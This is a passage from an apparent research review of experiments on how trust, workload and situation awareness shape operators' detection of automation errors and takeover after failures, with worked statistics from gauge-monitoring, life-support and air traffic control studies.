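People recognize a false alarm as soon as they check it but may not notice a miss, so false alarms may lower their opinion of the whole aid. The experiment can't separate this effect from distraction, because the aid prone to false alarms sounded 72 times and the miss-prone aid only 8. The evidence that false alarms are worse also comes mainly from the gauge task, since tracking error did not differ statistically significantly between the two groups.

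The students with the miss-prone aid caught nearly all its misses, even though they had a second task. They expected misses, had only one gauge to watch and had at least 18 seconds to respond. A green or red screen after each trial also showed them whether they had been right. That much warning and feedback may be enough to prevent complacency.

### How trust changes after each success and failure

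Feedback on every trial also lets researchers follow trust from one event to the next. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, showed 75 people a series of 150 pictures and then tested their memory. On each of 40 trials, a participant chose which of two pictures had appeared before, saw an aid's recommendation, and made a final choice. The participant then learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right on 70, 80 or 90 percent of trials, depending on the group.

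| Aid's recommendation | First choice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −5.0 |

Averaged across the rows, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by about 4.3 points and a right one raised it by about 1.6, so it took nearly three correct recommendations to make up for one error. Yang and colleagues call this a negativity bias. They cite an earlier experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Trust rose slightly while a pump worked and dropped sharply after each of its two faults.

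Some of the difference between the effects of failures and successes on trust would appear without any bias. Suppose a person's trust equals the share of recommendations that have been right so far. After 8 right out of 10, trust is 80 percent. Another right one raises it to 9 out of 11, a gain of 1.8 points, while a wrong one lowers it to 8 out of 11, a loss of 7.3 points. In general, a failure moves this person's trust m ÷ (1 − m) times as far as a success, where m is the current share. This person would show the observed ratio of about 2.7 when trust was 73 percent. Average trust at the end of the experiment was 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups, so simple counting could account for much of the asymmetry.

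A wrong recommendation lowered trust in the aid by 5.0 points when it misled a participant who had first chosen correctly, but by only 3.7 when the participant overruled it, a statistically significant difference. Counting the aid's errors can't explain this, because both errors were equally good evidence that the aid was unreliable. People partly forgave the error that did no damage. They also gave the aid more credit for being right when their own first choice had been wrong. An earlier computational model from the same research group represents trust with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe a running estimate of a success rate, and predicts people's trust ratings better than previous models.

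Participants in the picture task learned of every error the automation made. But in the gauge-monitoring task, participants who overlooked a miss saw only a green light, so they had no reason to trust the automation less.

### What imposed workload and reported trust each show

Experimenters can assign extra tasks at random, so the gauge experiments give fairly good evidence that competing work causes people to miss errors. Because they can't assign trust at random, they usually vary the automation's reliability and ask people how much they trust it, which leaves several possible explanations for any link between trust and error detection.

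Bailey and Scerbo found that as automation became more reliable, people trusted it more and monitored it less well. Trust may have caused the poorer monitoring, but more reliable automation also gives people less reason to check it, whatever they feel about it, and less practice at catching errors. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), the dissertation behind the article, also reports that people who expressed more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation monitored worse. But poor monitoring could also raise trust, since someone who overlooks most errors will think the automation is better than it is.

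Trust also only weakly predicts behaviour. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected published correlations between people's rated trust and how much they used automation or agreed with it. The weighted average was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2 percent of the differences between people. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, so trust may matter a good deal in some tasks and hardly at all in others. These correlations don't directly measure error detection, but if trust barely predicts whether people follow an aid, it is unlikely to be a strong general predictor of whether they catch its errors.

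One reason may be that people compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves. In Patton's experiments, people used automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. Prinzel compared two groups of participants who differed in how confident they were in their own monitoring but were equally good at a simple monitoring task. In the flight simulation, only the less confident participants showed complacency, and only when the automation's reliability was constant.

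Prinzel's results also show why imposed and reported workload should be treated separately. Making the tasks harder raised the average workload rating from 53 to 67. The more confident participants reported a higher workload overall than the less confident ones (63 against 58) and were also better at detecting errors, with A′ scores of 0.89 against 0.74. They probably reported a higher workload because they were doing more of the work, but the ratings alone might suggest that a higher workload helps people catch errors. When the tasks became hard, participants could hand the tracking over to automation, and 87 percent of the less confident participants did so, compared with none of the confident ones. Prinzel reports that the less confident participants then monitored better than the confident ones, which fits the evidence that competing work harms monitoring.

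How hard a task feels can affect people's use of automation separately from how hard the experimenter makes it. In Patton's first experiment, people managing a warehouse did not use automation more when the task was harder. In a later task, identifying hostile ships, use differed between the easiest and hardest of four levels, and in a third experiment, perceived workload influenced use. These results are about choosing to use automation, though, and people who hand over a task because it feels hard may check the automation more or less afterwards.

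### Students, short sessions and frequent errors

Most of these participants were students or other novices with an hour or two of practice. Even Prinzel's participants had flown for at most 110 hours. Mistakes also had little consequence for them. When a participant missed a gauge fault, the gauge reset itself after ten seconds and the simulated flight continued. Participants were told to give all three tasks equal attention, so some of what looks like complacency may have been a sensible way to divide effort, which would fit the rational-checking account.

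The errors were also far more frequent than in most working systems. The better automation in the gauge task missed 12 faults an hour, and the two unreliable aids in Dixon and colleagues' experiment each made 32 errors in 40 minutes. Yang and colleagues' memory test contained 4 to 12 errors and took most participants about nine minutes. Errors are still frequent in recent work. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulated driving experiment, included a silent failure in every automated trial and warned participants beforehand that the system might cause collisions.

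These limits probably bias the results in opposite directions. Novices with nothing at stake may monitor less carefully than professionals, so the experiments could exaggerate how many errors operators miss. But frequent errors and explicit warnings keep participants alert, and Bailey and Scerbo's results suggest that participants would monitor less well if errors were as rare as they are in actual use.

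## Laboratory experiments that vary how much is automated

The gauge and picture experiments kept the automation's job the same and varied how often it erred. Other experiments vary how much the automation does, for example by giving one group an aid that only diagnoses a fault and another group an aid that also deals with it. These experiments test the routine-failure trade-off, the claim that more automation improves performance while it works but worsens performance when it fails. Researchers also call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. Most of the experiments simulate a breakdown by taking the automation away. Fewer have it give wrong advice, and in those the trade-off is less consistent.

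### Planning decisions, moving targets and a chemical plant

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an influential early test that Endsley and Kiris ran in 1995. Participants did a planning task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and later had to plan without it. They then took longer to make decisions, and the slowdown was greatest in a group whose members had only needed to give the system their consent.

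Awareness was worse with more automation, but workload ratings did not differ significantly, so a lighter workload does not obviously explain the slower decisions. According to *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), passive participants still perceived low-level facts but were worse at understanding changes in the system, which Endsley calls comprehension. Many researchers took the experiment as a reason to prefer intermediate automation, which leaves some decisions to the person.

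In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) compared ten levels of automation in an experiment with 30 students. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen, and there were too many to eliminate them all. Participants earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. The task involved monitoring the screen, generating strategies, selecting one and carrying it out. At the lowest level the participant did all four jobs, and at higher levels the computer took over more of them.

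Each participant did four ten-minute trials. In two, control switched to manual three times, for a minute each. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and tested situation awareness with SAGAT. Participants dealt with the most boxes when the computer only helped carry out their choices, and fewer when it also helped generate strategies.

Endsley reported in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* (2000) that participants were slowest to recover after the switch to manual when they had been able to queue tasks in advance. Recovery did not get steadily slower as the level of automation rose. People can queue tasks even at quite low levels, such as the third of the ten, "batch processing", where the person makes all the choices and the computer carries them out. Being able to look away for a while may therefore affect recovery more than how many jobs the computer does.

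*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) appears to be Endsley and Kaber's fuller account of the same experiment. They measured awareness and recovery from failures in separate trials, so the results can't show whether participants who had lost track of the situation recovered more slowly.

*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) shows the trade-off more clearly, in an experiment at Idaho National Laboratory with a simulated chemical plant. With more automation, the plant stayed within its limits better in normal running, but awareness and control were poorer after a fault. An earlier experiment at the laboratory, with 101 psychology students, had found no differences in awareness between levels of automation. Le Blanc and colleagues suspect that those students had too little training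 and too many adjustments to make, so they may have struggled to follow the overall process under any level of automation.

### One aid in three versions

Manzey and colleagues built three versions of an automated aid and tested each after a breakdown and after an error. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When an alarm announced a fault, the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the student or the aid had to keep the affected gas within its range. The student also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

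The experimenters assigned 14 students to each of four groups. One group had no aid. The simplest aid gave a diagnosis, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third also carried out those actions if the student confirmed.

The test consisted of five 40-minute blocks with short breaks between them. Everyone worked by hand in the first block, the three aided groups had their aids in the next three, and everyone worked by hand again in the fifth. Each block contained six faults, which the aids always diagnosed correctly. In the fourth block the experimenters added a seventh fault, which the aids diagnosed wrongly. The experimenters had told the students beforehand that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it.

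| Aid | Time to identify a fault (seconds) | Time oxygen was out of range (seconds) | Students who got the seventh fault wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | 28.3 | 142.5 | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and advice | 28.5 | 137.6 | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, advice and action | 20.9 | 103.1 | 5 of 14 |

The times are averages for the three blocks with aids. While the aids worked, students who had one diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with 91 percent in the group without one. Students with the fullest aid benefited most. All three versions offered the same diagnoses, but these students identified faults faster, apparently because they accepted the diagnosis sooner. Their workload ratings also fell the most, and their carbon dioxide records improved immediately.

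The fifth block tested how well students performed after returning to manual control. Having had an aid did not visibly harm diagnosis, and students identified faults faster than in the first block. Students who had used the two simpler aids got considerably better at keeping the oxygen in range between the first block and the fifth, while those who had used the fullest aid got slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues describe this evidence as weak, and they had to pool the two simpler aids to get a significant difference.

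When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, far more students went wrong than did without an aid. The three aids did not differ significantly, and the most automated one had the fewest students who accepted its error, but groups of 14 are small enough to hide a moderate difference. The experiment found that students did worse with a more automated aid after a breakdown, but found no sign of this after a wrong diagnosis.

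### Eighteen experiments pooled

A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined this experiment with 17 others. Few of the original papers had reported how large their effects were, so the meta-analysts worked from statistical significance. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result. Conditions that did not differ significantly counted as tied. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1, when the two rankings are exactly opposite, to +1, when they are the same. With ties, the formula is

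tau = (C − D) ÷ √[(N − T₁)(N − T₂)]

where N is the number of pairs of conditions, C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. T₁ counts the pairs tied on degree and T₂ the pairs tied on result.

Manzey and colleagues' three aids make a good example, with manual control of the oxygen in the fifth block as the result:

| Pair of aids | Which has the higher degree? | Which group did better by hand? | Counts towards |
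|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis; diagnosis and advice | The second | Tied | T₂ |
| Diagnosis; diagnosis, advice and action | The second | The first | D |
| Diagnosis and advice; diagnosis, advice and action | The second | The first | D |

So N = 3, C = 0, D = 2, T₁ = 0 and T₂ = 1, which gives tau = −2 ÷ √(3 × 2) = −0.82, the figure in the meta-analysis. The experimenters called this evidence weak, but it becomes a strong negative correlation because the method counts any significant difference in full. If the same difference had just missed significance, tau for this experiment would have been zero.

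The meta-analysts averaged the taus, giving every experiment equal weight, and tested whether each average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Routine performance on secondary tasks | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
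| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The article's text gives the secondary-task figure as +0.03, which must be a misprint, because the taus from the eight experiments average 0.29. Three were strongly positive and five were zero.

More automation clearly helped routine performance, but the other results are less certain. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which ignore possible effects in the unexpected direction, and some experiments did find such effects. Doubling the p-values to allow for this leaves only the routine benefit below the usual 0.05 threshold. Of the nine experiments on return-to-manual performance, five had negative taus, two had zeros and two had positive ones. On that basis, the trade-off is more likely than not, but the evidence is not firm.

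The meta-analysis also counted performance as return-to-manual only when the automation had broken down completely. When people followed wrong advice or overlooked something the automation had missed, it classified the result under situation awareness. The figure of −0.34 therefore applies to how well people take over from failed automation and not to how well they catch its errors. The meta-analysis did not include a measure of trust.

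Later results are also mixed. In a 2022 experiment with simulated drones, every participant worked at three degrees of automation. The automation failed for one group but not for the other. If the trade-off held, more automation should have hurt the group that experienced failures and helped the other group. Degree and reliability each affected performance, but they did not interact significantly. Jamieson and Skraaning, who did not find the trade-off among nuclear operators, suspect that models predicting it may not describe how people behave in complex systems.

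### Where the drop begins

The meta-analysts proposed that most of the harm comes when automation goes from analysing information to choosing actions. They reasoned, much as Endsley does, that making the choices keeps people aware of the situation. In the six experiments that compared aids on either side of this boundary, the average tau for return-to-manual performance was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall.

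Only two of the six measured return-to-manual performance. One was Manzey and colleagues' experiment, with a tau of −0.82. The other, with a tau of −1, compared two aids on the same kind of process-control task, by day and again at night after participants had been awake for more than 20 hours. In an experiment with only two conditions, one significant difference is enough to produce a tau of −1.

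Manzey and colleagues also found the drop in manual performance at a different level of automation from the one proposed. Their second aid crossed the proposed boundary by telling students what to do, yet those students later performed as well by hand as students who had received only a diagnosis. Performance fell at the next level, where the aid also carried out the actions. This gives some reason to keep people practising the actions they may have to take over, but very little evidence for a boundary at choosing those actions.

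Even automation that acts does not always have this effect. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and others with an aid that acted unless the operator vetoed it. Participants with this aid did better after a complete breakdown than those whose aid only gave a diagnosis and recommendations. They had also spent more time checking its diagnoses. The difference may come from time pressure more than from the degree of automation, because the veto gave them a fixed interval for checking, whereas a confirm button lets people hurry.

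### Whether lost awareness is the cause

The usual explanation for operators' poor takeovers from automation is loss of situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) attributes out-of-the-loop problems to this loss, citing Endsley and Kiris. The explanation holds only if more automation reduces awareness and reduced awareness worsens operators' response to failure.

Seven of the pooled experiments had taus for both awareness and return-to-manual performance. More automation went with losses in both measures in three experiments and in neither measure in another three. The seventh, the experiment with sleep-deprived participants, had the worst possible tau for return-to-manual performance and a tau of zero for awareness. Across the seven, the two sets of taus correlate at about 0.67, but with so few experiments, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that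 far from zero about one time in ten.

One of the three double losses is also doubtful. Manzey and colleagues' first experiment didn't test awareness, so the meta-analysts had to infer it from behaviour, such as accepting the wrong diagnosis. The formula gives their tau of −0.71 when the unaided group ranks first and the three aided groups tie, so the value reflects having any aid rather than having a fuller one. Dekker and Hollnagel objected to inferring lost awareness from a missed error because the reasoning is circular.

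Lack of practice explains the loss in that experiment better than poor situation awareness does. The students who had used the fullest aid got worse only at stabilising the oxygen, which the aid had been doing for them, and they diagnosed faults as well as the others. The manual block began after a break and they faced each new fault from its start, so they had no unfolding emergency to lose track of.

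Manzey and colleagues' second experiment gives better evidence that awareness matters for catching errors. In it, 88 students used the fullest aid, which made a wrong diagnosis at the end. As soon as a student accepted or rejected that diagnosis, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, 73 could recall all the necessary readings.

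Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened them all, but four of them could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was actually much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

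Judged only by which readings they opened, those four students would have seemed to be careful checkers. However, the students answered the questions after making their decisions, so some answers may reflect those decisions. All 88 students also had the same degree of automation, so the experiment supports the link between awareness and error detection but not the link between automation and awareness.

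In the same experiment, half of the students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. Among students who worked through the full session, that one error lowered trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as trust returned, so a trust rating taken late in the session would have missed most of the early failure's effect. They opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent for students who had not seen the aid fail. Across the whole experiment, 2 of the 44 students with an early failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 without one.

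### When the automation errs instead of stopping

Two older experiments summarised by Manzey and colleagues did find that wrong advice does more harm at a higher degree of automation. Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid. Pilots often followed the wrong aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it, and the aid that recommended a response did more harm. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found much the same in a military command task, where wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid named a single best decision.

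An air traffic control experiment published in 2025 found the opposite for missed conflicts. Its 192 participants had one or both of two aids. The lower-degree aid highlighted pairs of aircraft that were in conflict or would pass close to each other, and the participant had to resolve the conflicts. The higher-degree aid resolved conflicts itself. The automation failed once for each participant.

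| Aids provided | What failed | Participants who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-degree only | The higher-degree aid | – |
| Both | The higher-degree aid only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Both | Both | 15 percentage points more |
| Lower-degree only | The lower-degree aid | 42 percentage points more |

Participants with only the lower-degree aid did worst by a wide margin, although they should have done best if more automation always made failures harder to handle. They probably used the highlighting to decide where to look, and so paid little attention to a conflict that wasn't highlighted. An obvious breakdown would not create this problem.

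Working highlighting was a real help to participants who had both aids. When only the higher-degree aid failed, they noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than participants without highlighting. Whether a designer should add it depends on how often the two aids fail together. Let q be the share of the higher-degree aid's failures in which the highlighting fails too. Adding the highlighting then changes the miss rate by

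15q − 8(1 − q)

percentage points, which is zero when q = 8 ÷ 23, or about 35 percent. Below that, the highlighting reduces missed failures of the higher-degree aid, and above it, the highlighting increases them. Two aids that take their aircraft positions from the same faulty source could easily fail together more often than that, while two with separate sources probably would not.

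## Studies that predict failure response from measured operator states

Most of the experiments described so far changed the automation or the workload and then recorded how operators responded. To compare trust, workload and awareness directly, a researcher has to measure all three shortly before the automation fails and test which best predicts the response. Two air traffic control experiments at the University of Western Australia come closest. They measured trust, workload and fatigue but not awareness, and their results conflict.

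### Two experiments with missed conflicts

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024; online 2022), in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, had 102 people supervise automation that found and resolved aircraft conflicts by itself but sometimes missed one. In a 2025 follow-up, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, the group gave 102 students the same automation and another 102 a lower-degree aid.

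In the follow-up, participants accepted aircraft into a sector and handed them off as they left, with about eight on the screen at once. They also had to keep the aircraft at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart. The higher-degree automation resolved a conflict by sending one of the two aircraft up 1,000 feet. The lower-degree aid highlighted every pair flying at the same height on converging paths, and participants had to judge which pairs would come too close. The automation missed six of the 30 conflicts that occurred over 90 minutes. The screen still showed the automation as active, so these were automation errors. An alarm sounded only once the aircraft were too close.

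Every three minutes the simulation paused and participants rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task from 1 to 10. The misses came about three minutes after a rating, but only one rating in five preceded a miss, so the pauses did not warn participants that a miss was coming.

In the 2022 experiment, when people's trust rose above their own average, they responded more slowly to the next missed conflict. This happened only in people whose average trust was at least as high as the sample's, and the effect was strongest in those with high trust, at 9.79 seconds per scale point. That is large compared with the 12.1-second difference between the two kinds of automation in 2025. Rising fatigue made people who were less tired than most respond 5.24 seconds faster per point, perhaps because they noticed they were tiring and tried harder. Workload had no effect.

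### What a one-point change does to the odds

The main results of the 2025 experiment concern whether participants caught a missed conflict at all. Griffiths and colleagues analysed this with a multilevel logistic model, which separates differences between people from changes within each person over the session.

Suppose a controller's workload ratings average 5 over the session, while the average for all participants is 6. The controller's last two ratings before a miss are 7 and 8, which average 7.5. The between-person value is 5 − 6 = −1, and the within-person value is 7.5 − 5 = +2.5. This controller generally finds the work easier than others do but is much busier than usual at that moment. The model is

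ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁D + b₂B + b₃W + b₄BW + u

where p is the chance of catching the conflict, D is the degree of automation, B is the between-person value and W is the within-person value. The term BW lets a change matter more for some people than for others, as rising trust did in 2022. The last term, u, gives each person their own starting level. Without it, the model would treat six responses from each of 204 people as if they came from 1,224 different people.

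The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds of catching a conflict, meaning the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it. An 80 percent chance gives odds of 4 to 1. Because the model adds terms on a logarithmic scale, each one-point change multiplies or divides the odds by a fixed amount. With both kinds of automation pooled, a one-point rise in workload above a person's own average divided the odds by 1.75. The same rise in fatigue divided them by 1.40, and the same rise in trust multiplied them by 1.36.

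The article describes the workload result as participants being "1.75 times less likely" to resolve a conflict, but the 1.75 applies to the odds, not the probability. An 80 percent chance is odds of 4, which become 4 ÷ 1.75 = 2.29, or a chance of 2.29 ÷ 3.29, about 70 percent. Dividing 80 percent by 1.75, an easy misreading, would give 46 percent. The table repeats the odds calculation for three starting chances, which are assumed for illustration and are not catch rates from the experiment.

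| Assumed usual chance of catching a miss | Workload one point up | Fatigue one point up | Trust one point up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 42% | 58% |
| 80% | 70% | 74% | 84% |
| 95% | 92% | 93% | 96% |

The effect compounds, so for the controller who was 2.5 points busier than usual, the model divides the odds by 1.75 to the power 2.5, or about 4. This would lower an 80 percent chance to about 50 percent.

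Workload has the largest effect per point, but trust would make more difference in practice if trust ratings usually moved by two points and workload ratings by half a point. The effects also can't be added together, because Griffiths and colleagues ran a separate model for each state, and workload and fatigue tended to rise together. Adding the two effects for a controller who is both busier and more tired than usual could count the same problem twice.

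Differences between people predicted less. People who were more tired on average over the session caught fewer conflicts, with the odds of catching one divided by 1.13 for each additional point of fatigue. Average workload and average trust predicted nothing in the pooled analysis. No state predicted how fast people responded.

Time on task and how hard each conflict was to see could also explain the within-person effects, because the model includes neither. Anything that worsened over the 90 minutes could look like an effect of fatigue. If the hardest conflict to see happened to follow the busiest stretch of traffic, high workload would predict the miss without causing it. About 63 percent of the variation in catching conflicts was within people. Changing states could explain much of that variation, but some of it must come from differences between the six conflicts.

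### Why the results did not replicate

The next table shows what happened when a person's state rose by one point above their own average.

| State | 2022, higher-degree | 2025, higher-degree | 2025, lower-degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Slower by 9.79 seconds, mainly in people with high trust | No effect | Odds of a catch × 1.54 |
| Workload | No effect | Odds of a catch ÷ 1.51 | Odds of a catch ÷ 2.02, and slower by 5.76 seconds |
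| Fatigue | Faster by 5.24 seconds in people with low fatigue | No effect | Odds of a catch ÷ 1.71 |

The first two columns should match because both groups had 102 students and used the same automation, but all three results differed. Trust and fatigue no longer had an effect, while workload, which had made no difference in 2022, now did.

People will often want to use the trust finding, but it reversed between 2022 and 2025. Trust had a harmful effect on speed in 2022, with automation that resolved conflicts, and a helpful effect on accuracy in 2025, which was significant only with the aid that highlighted pairs of aircraft. In principle, both could be true, because response time exists only for conflicts that operators catch. An operator who catches a conflict at the last moment instead of missing it raises both their accuracy and their average response time. But this doesn't explain why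 trust had no effect on either measure in the 2025 group with the original automation.

The data don't support the conclusion that trust helps with aids that highlight but not with automation that acts. The model did not fit better when Griffiths and colleagues let the effect of each state depend on the degree of automation. One effect can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them is well within chance.

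Griffiths and colleagues now regard their 2022 trust result as counterintuitive. They suggest that trust can rise because a person better understands what the automation will do, which would help them spot what it has missed. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test how well participants could predict the automation. The explanation also fits poorly with the attention theories, which hold that people who trust an aid direct their attention elsewhere.

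A simpler possibility is that trust partly reflected workload. When traffic is easy to handle, people may feel that the automation is doing well and also have time to check it. Patton describes an experiment in which trust fell as workload rose. The air traffic data were analysed with a separate model for each state, which could not have distinguished the effect of trust from that of workload.

The 2025 participants also spent an extra hour judging 560 pairs of aircraft by hand before the main task, and they reported more fatigue and workload during the main task than the 2022 participants had. Their accuracy and speed were about the same, so Griffiths and colleagues doubt that the extra hour explains the failed replication, but they think the higher workload may have made workload's harmful effect easier to detect. If so, workload would matter only above some level, as the theories with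 a peak at moderate workload predict, but nobody specified that level beforehand.

Chance is another possible explanation. If a first estimate only just reaches significance and the true effect is exactly that large, an identical experiment will find it significant only about half the time. The studies also ran many tests, which made false positives more likely. The pooled 2025 analysis alone included 24, covering a between-person effect, a within-person effect and an interaction for each of four states on two outcomes. If no state had any effect, about one of these tests would be significant by chance. Four were significant, all on accuracy.

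The workload result is more credible than the other 2025 results because it appeared with both kinds of automation. It favours overload over underload as an explanation of missed errors, even where the automation resolved most conflicts by itself. However, participants accepted and handed off aircraft throughout, so the task was probably never quiet enough to test underload properly.

### Where awareness might fit

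Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness because the experiment was already long and more questions would have interrupted it further. They say measuring awareness would be valuable, since losing it is the usual explanation for poor takeovers.

Because the model omits situation awareness, the workload result has two possible explanations. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload increased among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. Busy controllers may therefore miss conflicts because they have lost track of the traffic. Alternatively, they may know where the aircraft are but have no time to compare their paths. Adding awareness to the model should shrink the effect of workload in the first case but not in the second. The remedies would also differ,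 since a better display could restore awareness but would not give controllers more time.

There is much more evidence on how situation awareness relates to performance in general. A 2021 meta-analysis by Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues combined 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between the two. If both scores are normally distributed, a person with above-average awareness would have about a 58 percent chance of above-average performance, compared with 50 percent if there were no correlation. The plausible range for individual effects ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness might predict performance well in one task and hardly at all in another. Bakdash and colleagues conclude that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

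*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, reports a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Of the seven influences it examined, task type had the strongest association with situation awareness. The two meta-analyses cover some of the same years and probably some of the same experiments, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

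Neither average is specific to automation failures. Performance in a simulated flight or a driving task may depend on steering, speed and practice as well as on knowing what is happening. Catching an automation error should depend more on awareness, because an operator who doesn't know what the aircraft are doing has nothing to compare with the automation's output. If so, 0.26 could understate how much awareness matters for error handling. The life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues also suggests this.

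### People's ratings of their own awareness

In a study like the 2025 one, another 1-to-10 rating during each pause, this time of situation awareness, would probably measure something other than awareness, although it would be easy to collect. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and found that self-ratings diverge strongly from tests with factual questions. A few studies reported moderate correlations between the two, but most found no significant correlation.

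The studies that Moens and colleagues cite suggest that self-ratings of situation awareness reflect workload and confidence. Scores on the Situational Awareness Rating Technique rise with scores on the NASA-TLX. They also depend on how the task turned out, because people who have just done well tend to rate their awareness highly even when a factual test would show that they had little. Ratings collected after an automation failure would therefore appear to predict success even though the success had produced the high ratings.

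One experiment used a questionnaire that scores both the accuracy of people's answers about the situation and their confidence in those answers. People who rated their own awareness higher tended to be more confident but less accurate. This is a single study, but it is a good reason not to treat self-rated awareness and accuracy as interchangeable measures.

Factual tests such as SAGAT have stronger support. SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 that used it as intended. These percentages measure how often it detected a difference, not how large the differences were. The differences were also between conditions, such as two displays, so the results don't show that a person's score predicts whether that person will catch an error.

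In an alternative called SPAM, people answer questions while the task continues and can postpone answering until they are less busy. It detected expected differences in only 64 percent of studies. Its scores also correlate with workload, so it would be a poor choice for an experiment meant to separate workload from situation awareness.

### Stated trust and what people do

Trust ratings also predict behaviour only weakly. Patton's average correlation between trust and use is 0.15. The largest correlation in the underlying data, 0.71, looks doubtful because it came from only six people and has a 95 percent interval from about −0.24 to 0.97. The same article also reported a correlation of −0.16 from six people. The largest samples, with 360 people, gave correlations of 0.30 for a lower degree of automation and 0.09 for a higher one.

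Monitoring may be closer to error detection, since people can't notice an error in something they never look at. Patton reports a stronger average correlation between trust and monitoring, −0.31, with more trusting people looking at the automation less. But this average comes from just three correlations in two studies, with 41 people in total, and it counts a group of six as much as the others. Weighting by sample size weakens the correlation to about −0.27. The direction agrees with the theories, but the size is very uncertain.

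Patton also reviewed experiments in which workload was raised. In one, people looked at the automated task less although their trust hadn't changed, and in another they did so although their trust had fallen. Busy people can evidently neglect automation without trusting it more, which supports treating workload as a separate influence and not just as something that strengthens the effect of trust.

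Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found that as automation became more reliable, people's trust ratings rose twice as fast as their dependence on it. A designer who judged an improvement by a trust questionnaire would therefore overestimate the change in behaviour. Trust and dependence both rise with reliability, which may be why researchers so often use one as a proxy for the other, but there is little correlation between them across people using the same system.

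Professionals also show the gap. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes each, every aviator managed four tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation that was 70 or 90 percent reliable. Before the trials, the aviators completed a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they completed the Jian trust scale.

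Neither trust score predicted how long the aviators left the automation on, either when they switched it on themselves or when a prompt suggested it. The automation's actual reliability made no difference to its use either, though five minutes may be too short to tell 70 percent reliability from 90. The kind of task did matter. The aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 cases and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24.

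The aviators were also more likely to accept a prompt to switch on the automation when their workload was higher. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they didn't. Using the automation improved their task scores but did not lower their workload ratings, perhaps because they still felt they had to supervise it.

A sample of 17 could easily miss a weak effect of trust. With one measurement per person, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.48 to be significant, and a true correlation of 0.15 would produce one that large less than one time in ten. The result is therefore compatible with Patton's average, but it suggests that trust ratings are unlikely to correlate strongly with what aviators do. Like Patton's correlations, it concerns the use of automation rather than the handling of its errors.

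### Differences in ability

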